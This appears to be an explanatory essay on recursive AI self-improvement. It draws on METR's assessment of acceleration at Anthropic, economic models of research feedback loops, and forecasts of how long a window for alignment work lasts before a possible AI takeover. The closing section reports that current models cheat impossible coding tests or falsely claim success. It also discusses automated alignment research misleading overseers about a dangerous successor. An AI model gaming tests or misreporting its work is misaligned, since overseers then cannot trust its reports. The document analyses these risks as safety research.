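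Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to make the same point about whole companies. Each task a company hands over to AI speeds up its research by more than the previous one did, so keeping people in the remaining steps gives up more and more speed. Competition adds to the pressure to automate those steps, because companies expect that an early lead in using AI to build AI could become permanent.

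However, the 80% applies to individual sessions. A project may lose much less time, because a researcher can leave four sessions waiting while dealing with a fifth. Some of the waiting is presumably for trivial approvals, such as permission to run a command, which a company could drop at little risk. But the waiting may also include the time a person needs to decide whether a surprising result is real.

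### Experiments, training runs and harder problems

Even if AI researchers never had to wait for anyone, they would still need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training runs of its products and the other 90% for experiments. AI researchers with a thousand times as many ideas would have to share those chips, and they would also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

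How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If it can, AI researchers could learn more from fewer or smaller tests. But if every idea needs its own large test, extra researchers will soon lack the computing power to test their ideas. Two economists tried to settle this by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. As an easy first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

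Small tests may also be misleading. According to one study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, better algorithms made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many improvements help only large models, a developer needs ever larger training runs to benefit from them. In the most extreme case, capabilities would stop improving soon after the developer stopped adding computing power, however good its algorithms became. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. They might look for other kinds if computing power stopped growing.

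Faster thinking doesn't shorten training runs. Suppose a new model takes nine months of research and then three months of training. If the research becomes 50 times as fast, it takes less than a week. The whole cycle still takes more than three months, so new models arrive only about four times as often.

Training time limits progress less than it seems to. AI researchers can keep working during a training run, so the next model may incorporate several years' worth of their discoveries. The run mainly delays the feedback, since the discoveries don't produce better AI researchers until someone has trained a model with them. Runs can also overlap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. This shows that a company need not wait many months between improved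 models, though it doesn't show how long each run took.

More researchers also duplicate more of each other's work. Economists often assume that research output grows more slowly than the number of researchers. If it grew with the square root of their number, for example, 100 times as many researchers would make only ten times as many discoveries. Copies of one AI model may duplicate more work than people do, because their shared training will tend to give them the same ideas. High serial speed helps avoid this duplication, since a researcher that works ten times as fast can build on its own results instead of unknowingly repeating a colleague's.

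Finally, ideas get harder to find. Economists have found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires more and more research, presumably because people make the easy improvements first. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed, and AI researchers would only reach that limit sooner.

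### When progress sustains its own acceleration

But better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, worked out when this loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the developer adds no more staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

It happens if an improvement in algorithms makes AI researchers so much better that they go on to find a further improvement that is larger in percentage terms. The condition is:

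*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here, when algorithms become 1% more efficient, so that training to a given level of capability takes about 1% less computing power, capabilities rise by *c*%. When capabilities rise by 1%, research effort (the combined work of people, AI agents and experiments) rises by *e*%. When research effort rises by 1%, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by *r*%. Ideas getting harder to find makes *r* smaller, and the bottlenecks described above make *e* smaller.

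Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, *c* is about 6.5. They had almost no direct evidence about *e*, so they calculated that it would have to be about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

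They then estimated the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

With *e* at 0.09, the product in the formula is about 0.6. An initial improvement in algorithms would lead to a second one about 60% as large, then a third one 60% as large as the second, and so on. The total improvement would be about two and a half times the initial one, but the loop wouldn't sustain itself.

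Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true product may be lower. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The threshold is uncertain too. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported 9%. The calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and they don't claim that it does.

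Even a loop that sustains itself may not do so for long. AI agents might greatly improve one part of the training process until another part, which they can't improve, limits further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities where a system can easily check its answers, such as coding and mathematics, than in everything at once. That could still be dangerous, because hacking is partly a narrow ability of this kind.

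The argument about the window doesn't require a self-sustaining acceleration. If a developer replaced most of its slow human work with fast AI work, *m* might jump to 10 and then fall as ideas got harder to find. A narrow window could close before *m* fell. A self-sustaining acceleration could also start slowly, with *m* at 2 and rising gradually.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the size of *m* comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

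Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic let it see. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and of the computing power used for training, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff and regularly met two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

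METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. This estimate includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, which left out the most recent ones, was about 1.7.

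METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the speedup were actually 1.3 or 3 times. So *m* was probably about 2 for one company and one kind of task. Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period, so *m* might be slightly higher if measured against a time before they had any.

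METR attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to between 1.5 and 2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Anthropic's staff said AI was mainly assisting human researchers rather than doing research by itself, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

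METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the view that *m* must soon stop rising, but METR wasn't confident in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

The result surprised many. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because progress depends heavily on computing power and returns to research diminish quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment now accept the estimate of about 2, but some disagreement remains.

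Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. This is some confirmation, because he has seen the data, but he is not an independent observer.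 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

### Why twelvefold productivity might only double progress

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. One might expect a 12-fold productivity gain to make AI progress much more than twice as fast.

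Amdahl's law can account for the whole gap. If 55% of the work that determines the pace of progress becomes 12 times as fast and the other 45% doesn't speed up, progress becomes about twice as fast. That 45% could consist of experiments, training runs and decisions that only a few people can make.

A common economic model gives a similar answer without assuming that any part of the work is fixed. In this model, extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and each input matters in proportion to its share of the costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. Multiplying researchers' productivity by 12 then multiplies total research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3.

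The figure of twelve may also measure the amount of work people do rather than its value. When code takes little effort to write, people write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa of METR studied a related figure from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, but didn't increase it eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

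Productivity claims are hard to interpret unless people say what they are comparing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the earlier claim of a fourfold gain strictly, to mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up all AI assistance and every technical employee instead worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who claims to be 12 times as productive may only mean that a typical coding task takes a twelfth of the time.

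People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's (2025) trial with experienced software developers, participants felt faster with AI tools but took 19% longer to finish their tasks. Those tools were much weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff used in 2026, so the result doesn't show much about how useful AI is now, but it is a reason to distrust people's impressions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. The figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls and has similar weaknesses.

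Timing might also explain part of the gap. Employees described the help they got from the newest internal model, while the AECI measured models that researchers had developed over the previous year, mostly with weaker assistants. If the newest model is much more useful, the benefit will appear only in later models, and *m* may still be rising.

By Amdahl's law, *m* can't reach 10 while more than a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, however fast the AI researchers are. If close to half of the work at Anthropic is still slow, as in the example above, most of that slow work would also have to speed up for *m* to reach 10.

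### Naam's objections and the role of spending

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop between better AI and faster research would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects progress to remain very fast compared with other technologies, and AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point. But because research has diminishing returns, he doubts that this will lead to runaway acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough.

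Cunningham and colleagues' figures look less pessimistic, since the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong to go from 9% to 15% per ECI point. Most of that difference disappears if the fourfold gain applies only to people's work and people's work is a third of research effort. Total effort would then have risen by a factor of only 1.6 over the 16 points, or about 3% per point, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong.

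METR's later finding doesn't refute Naam's estimate, which concerns progress that sustains itself. Anthropic was steadily adding chips and staff as its progress doubled, so an *m* of 2 is compatible with a loop that would fade if the company stopped adding them.

Naam's other objection concerns the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. A benchmark from METR suggests that the best models reliably do coding tasks that would take a person several hours. But in OpenAI's records of its own research, its models succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and in July this length did not exceed its average for January to July.

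Newer data from two companies gave much the same result. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% task length at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability indices and METR's benchmark were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might do them up to ten times faster. Even allowing for that, the estimates were at least three or four times too long.

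These figures are strong evidence against AI systems soon running long research projects alone. They are weaker evidence against a doubling of progress, because METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic came mainly from AI helping people. A model that needs correction every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day's work. But if it keeps needing those corrections, the human part of the work won't shrink much further, and *m* is unlikely to rise far above 2.

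Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR found that training computing power did not grow faster than before, but this answers only part of their argument, because companies can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. METR accepts that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

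Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. In its list of limitations, METR likewise acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. METR also notes that the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. A doubling on that index could therefore overstate progress on the messier tasks that Naam has in mind.

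METR also lists reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen further, Anthropic was continuing to automate its research, and the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects. Judging how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from spending would require the evidence that Anthropic redacted. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

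## How long the window lasts in calendar time

METR's estimate puts *m* at about 2 for one company. If *m* stayed at 2, the window's length in calendar years would be half its width in baseline years. For the window to last only weeks, it would have to be very narrow, or *m* would have to rise far above 2 before the window closed.

### Constant and growing multipliers

If the window is two baseline years wide and *m* is constant, *T* = *D*/*m* gives 52 weeks when *m* is 2, about 10 weeks when *m* is 10 and about 2 weeks when *m* is 50. These figures and those in the next example are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *D* and METR's estimate of *m* for Anthropic goes no higher than 3.

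If *m* grows during the window, each small step of progress takes a time equal to its size divided by *m* at that moment, and the window lasts as long as all the steps together. Suppose *m* starts at 2 and doubles with every half baseline year of progress. After *x* baseline years it is 2 × 4ˣ, and a window two baseline years wide lasts

*T* = ∫₀² d*x* / (2 × 4ˣ) = (1 − 1/16) / (2 ln 4) ≈ 0.34 years,

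or about 18 weeks.

| Progress since the window opened, in baseline years | *m* | Weeks gone | Weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 32 | 17.6 | 0 |

The first quarter of the progress takes about nine weeks, which is more than half the window, and the last quarter takes about one week. This makes it easy to act too late. A company that spent the six weeks after that first quarter confirming the trend and agreeing on a response would have about two weeks left, and its AI systems would be improving more than five times as fast as when the window opened. Luisa Rodriguez makes a similar point in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that each successive model arrives sooner than the last, so people have less time to check it before it helps to build the next.

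Making such a window close later gains very little calendar time. If better safeguards let people stay in control for one more baseline year of progress, they would gain five weeks at a constant *m* of 10. In the example with a growing *m*, they would gain six days, because *m* has already reached 32. Opening the window half a baseline year earlier, while *m* was still rising from 1 to 2, would add almost 19 weeks and more than double the total. So a good way to gain calendar time is to get valuable alignment research out of somewhat weaker AI systems.

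### Estimates that start from automated research

*AI 2027* forecast that the transition from superhuman coders to superintelligence would take about a year. In its scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI systems pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The forecast was based partly on a survey described in *ai 2027*, a page about the project. The survey asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go if they had many AI assistants but no extra computing power. Most guessed, without having used such assistants, that it would go somewhat faster, and the forecasters assumed that such gains would compound.

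*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) gives a more explicit calculation. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate the time from when AI systems have fully automated AI research to when progress is ten times as fast as today. Neither point depends on what AI systems could do to people, so the result doesn't directly measure the length of the window.

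The calculation follows the quality of AI software, *A*, which grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Here *c* sets the initial pace, *λ* measures how much research output rises with research labour, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that after full automation, software twice as good gives a developer twice as much research labour. Progress then accelerates if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. Their central values are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4.

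At today's pace, *A* doubles about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling speeds up progress by about 31%, so the next one takes 76% as long. After eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. At that speed, developers make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The five weeks may come too late to matter for the window. Eight and a half doublings would take 38 months at today's pace, so developers would have made more than three baseline years of software progress before reaching the tenfold speed. If the window opened at full automation and was two baseline years wide, it would close after about 14 months, before progress became ten times as fast. If the same window opened only once progress was ten times as fast, it would last about six weeks.

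The calculation could overestimate the time, because it starts from today's pace of research. If replacing people with AI systems immediately doubled that pace, everything afterward would take half as long. The calculation could also greatly underestimate the time, because it leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues discuss these shortages and the time that training runs take, but say there is little evidence about how much they would slow progress.

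Much also depends on *r*, which other researchers had estimated in three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, values at which progress would gradually slow down. The estimates may be too high because they come from years when developers were also adding computing power very quickly, and some of the progress attributed to better algorithms may have come from the extra chips. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which may make them too low.

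The assumption that research labour doubles when software quality doubles matters just as much. It amounts to setting *e* × *c* to 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, *r* × *e* × *c* > 1. Their figures for today's partly automated research put *e* × *c* at about 0.6. Chan and colleagues' result therefore depends on full automation making the loop much stronger than it is now. This is plausible, since people would no longer be doing part of the work at human speed.

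Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought also started from full automation when they estimated in 2025 how fast and how large such an explosion would be. They treated three things as uncertain: how much automation would initially speed up research, how fast returns would diminish, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that developers would make more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that they would make more than ten. A window two baseline years wide would last eight months if *m* averaged 3, and ten weeks if it averaged 10.

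Ryan Greenblatt gave an even wider range in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. His median guess was that automating an AI company would make progress perhaps 20 times as fast for some months or years. At that speed, two baseline years take about five weeks. But he also gave a one-in-four chance that progress would be at best barely faster than before, most likely because the AI researchers would be waiting for computing power.

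### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their new forecasts start from the present, so they include both the time until AI systems can take over AI research and the time from then until those systems are dangerous.

Mowshowitz quotes an update by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which could take over AI research. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work. They put the chance that it arrives before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

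These dates imply a short interval between the milestones. A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 must also see at least a 50% chance that AI systems will go from their current level, past SAR, to TED-AI in about 13 months. But the window could close before or after TED-AI arrives, because TED-AI is not defined by an ability to escape human control.

The same group has revised its forecasts before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* shortened the forecasts only slightly. Then Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest single reason for the group's new dates was METR's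 report, and Anthropic redacted much of that report's reasoning. Since one report contributed so much to a three-year shift, the forecasts could easily move again.

Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction, but he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Paul Christiano's forecast attracted more attention. He co-invented RLHF, used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he was speaking for himself. In lectures that month, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within 6 to 12 months (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems make the decisions and people can't stop them. A takeover in this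 sense is close to the latest point at which the window could end.

Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues on its current path without slowing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also thinks developers could make ten years of progress in one. With an average *m* of 10, a window of two baseline years would last about ten weeks, but Christiano did not give a figure for the window.

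He based the forecast on AI systems' recent results in mathematics and computer science, and on METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns. He told his audience that his probabilities don't come from a quantitative model and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. His one-in-three estimate implies a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year, even if nobody slows down.

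### Reasons to expect years

The most common view among people who worry about AI takeover is that the extreme risks are a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine says only an outlier thinks a government could be overthrown within months. It adds that the AI safety community is small and that outsiders dispute many of its premises.

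Some forecasts of years differ less from the forecasts of months than they appear to, because they are measured from an earlier point. In 2023, Tom Davidson predicted that AI systems would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. His forecast was therefore about four years from the 20% mark but at most one year from full automation, which is similar to the forecast in *AI 2027*.

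Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compared influential forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google used AI in their own work. The forecasts predicted that by 2027, AI systems would complete tasks that would take people years. But between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so the gap between forecast and practice widened.

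Naam's evidence is mainly about when a strictly defined window will open. If AI systems can't complete long research projects alone for another five years, top-level automated alignment research may also be five years away. The evidence is less useful for estimating how long the window would last after that. Even if progress towards full automation is slow, research could accelerate rapidly once people no longer hold it up, although whatever makes real work so much harder than benchmarks might slow that acceleration too.

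If the loop never becomes self-sustaining and *m* settles at 2, a window of two baseline years lasts one year, and a window of five baseline years lasts two and a half. People would have less time than at the old rate of progress, but they could still measure, discuss and revise in the usual way.

### Predicting the date and noticing in time

A curve fitted to accelerating growth can give a precise date for an event that never happens. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* before asking how well anyone could predict an intelligence explosion.

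They keep the equation that Chan and colleagues used but replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality, and the better the software, the sooner the next improvement tends to arrive. An explosion is the moment when quality becomes infinite. This can't happen in reality, and Chan and colleagues regard it as the point where the equation breaks down, but it gives the model a definite date to predict. The explosion is certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

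Even without randomness, Chan and colleagues' central values give an explosion after 11.5, 16.7 or 19 months, depending on how one interprets software doubling in quality every 4.5 months.

Randomness makes the date uncertain. In this model, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the average time remaining, and it is greater when each improvement is larger. The model's formulas imply that if each improvement doubles quality, the standard deviation of the remaining time is about 37% of its average. That is about seven weeks when the average is 20 weeks, and almost two weeks when it is five. If each improvement is only 1%, the standard deviation is about 4% of the average.

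All of this assumes that the forecaster knows *r*, the strength of the loop, which nobody does. If *r* could be anywhere around 1, including just above it, very long waits are likely enough to make the average waiting time infinite, even assuming that *r* is above 1 and the explosion is therefore certain. Forecasters are close to this situation, since two of the three estimates that Chan and colleagues use have ranges that extend both above and below 1.

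Li and colleagues also calculate how much evidence an observer needs to tell an accelerating process from one in which improvements arrive at a constant rate. Their observer has ideal conditions, seeing every improvement as it arrives and knowing both the original rate and the exact acceleration to look for. The number of improvements the observer has to see is approximately

*n* ≈ (12*z*²)^(1/3) × *ℓ*^(−2/3)

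where *ℓ* is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, and *z* is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of either kind of mistake.

With Chan and colleagues' central values, the observer needs about 130 improvements of 1%, which take about 40% of the expected time until the explosion. If the improvements are 10% each, about 29 are enough, but they take about two-thirds of that time. The estimates for 10% improvements are rough because the formula is less accurate for large steps. An explosion driven by a few large discoveries would therefore be harder to date and to notice early.

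Real observers see only model releases, benchmark scores and company reports, and they have to work out which of these reflect a real improvement. At Anthropic, benchmark scores began rising almost twice as fast around October 2025. In an August 2026 report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is two years of progress in one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR later judged that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's own estimate of the acceleration appeared in November, about 13 months after the scores began rising faster, and still ranged from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3.

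METR only began its work in August, so someone looking for the change from the start could have found it sooner. But the work itself took 11 weeks. In the example with a growing *m*, an 11-week assessment that began the day the window opened would end with less than seven weeks left and about two-thirds of the progress still to come.

Li and colleagues found that a fixed delay between finding an improvement and benefiting from it, such as a training run, prevents an explosion in their model. However short the delay, quality never becomes infinite in a finite time. Progress still accelerates, and with *r* at about 1.4, its pace eventually doubles roughly every two delays. If each improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, the pace would double about every six months. If developers could instead update an existing model every two weeks, it would double about once a month.

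The model's numbers are illustrations, and Li and colleagues say they are not forecasts of AI development. The equation is simple, and its central values come from the same limited evidence as before. The detection results are more useful than the dates, because a real observer would face all the difficulties of the ideal one and many more.

### What must hold for the answer to be weeks

A window lasts less than ten weeks only if *m*, averaged over calendar time, is more than about five times the window's width in baseline years. For a window half a baseline year wide, the threshold is about 2.6, which is within METR's range for Anthropic today. The threshold is more than 10 for a window of two baseline years and more than 20 for a window of four.

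For the window to last only weeks, it must also open late. If AI systems only have to speed up human researchers to count, the window has been open for months. A window of weeks therefore has to open with AI systems that do whole projects or match top experts, and those systems must arrive when *m* is already high or about to jump. If valuable alignment research can begin while *m* is still near 2, the early part of the window alone may last months.

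For *m* to get that high, AI systems would have to take over nearly all the work that sets the pace of research, including the judgement that agents lacked in the 2026 tests. Experiments and training runs would have to delay them much less than they do now. If the window is wide, *m* would also have to stay high. Developers would have to keep going at full speed too.

Nobody has shown that these conditions can't be met together, but most published estimates suggest months. *AI 2027* allowed about a year for the transition to superintelligence, and Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would take about a year and a half to become ten times as fast. The estimates fall to weeks for the last stretch of an acceleration, or for a narrow window that opens when the acceleration is well under way.

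## Whether alignment research speeds up as much as capability research

Automated researchers could do a great deal of AI research in ten weeks, even though that seems hopelessly short for a hard scientific problem. If they did thousands of years of work every week, as Jan Leike imagined when talking to Filan, calendar weeks would be a poor measure of how much alignment research gets done.

In Greenblatt's faster scenario, 20,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person, do about 19,000 years of work a week. If 5% of them worked on alignment, they would do nearly a thousand years of alignment work a week, or nearly ten thousand in ten weeks. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum post, puts the number of human alignment researchers at about 300. They would need more than 30 years to do what the AI researchers would do in those ten weeks.

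But in those ten weeks, each of the thousand AI researchers would do only 500 weeks of thinking, a little under ten years. The total would therefore be like a thousand people working for a decade, not like ten thousand years of research in which each generation builds on the last.

### When calendar time cancels out

Let *A* be the alignment work that has to be finished before the window closes, in baseline years of alignment work. One such year is what the field achieved in a calendar year when AI systems helped little. (This *A* has nothing to do with the software quality in the previous section.) With AI researchers, the work goes *a* times as fast. Let *h* be the calendar time that nothing can shorten, such as the time people take to decide whether they accept a result. If that time can't overlap with the research, the work is finished in time only if

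*A*/*a* + *h* ≤ *D*/*m*

Suppose *A* is 1 and *a* is 10, so the research takes about five weeks. If *D* is 2 and *m* is 10, the window lasts about ten weeks and the research fits easily. If people also need six weeks of fixed time, the total is about 11 weeks, which is longer than the window.

Without any fixed time, the condition becomes *A*/*D* ≤ *a*/*m*. Doubling both *a* and *m* doesn't affect whether it holds, because the research time and the window both halve. The objection is therefore right that if alignment research speeds up as much as capability research and never has to wait for anything, a two-week window is as good as a one-year window.

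Even a little fixed time changes this. In the table, *A* stays at 1, *D* stays at 2, and both kinds of research speed up equally.

| *a* and *m* | Length of the window | Time the alignment work takes | Time left for fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 10 | 10.4 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 50 | 2.1 weeks | 1 week | 1 week |

A decision that takes people a month fits easily into the first case, barely into the second and not at all into the third.

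The effect of a high *m* also depends on its cause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if capabilities advance twice as fast, AI systems at each level of ability can help with safety research for only half as long before better ones replace them. That reduces the amount of safety work they do if the extra speed comes from something alignment research doesn't share, such as more chips for training. But if it comes from AI researchers who work twice as fast on both problems, they do the same amount of safety work in half the time.

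Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the worst case, in which huge numbers of fast AI systems advance capabilities while safety research still moves at human speed. Unless alignment turned out to be easy, people would have to greatly slow capability research. In the terms used here, *a* would be 1 and *m* would be 10 or more, so one baseline year of alignment work would still take a full year.

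### Results that are hard to check

Capability researchers usually have a clear target. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and test again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, but they can't safely give it that chance. So they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately made deceptive, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system.

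Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous successor is safe even if no AI researcher is trying to deceive anyone.

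One reason is that where people judge badly, training on human feedback removes only the errors they notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because no human researcher would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Later research might also depend on arguments that people can't follow.

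Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but errors will be harder to catch when the task is to judge whether an experiment on a small model provides any evidence about a much more capable one.

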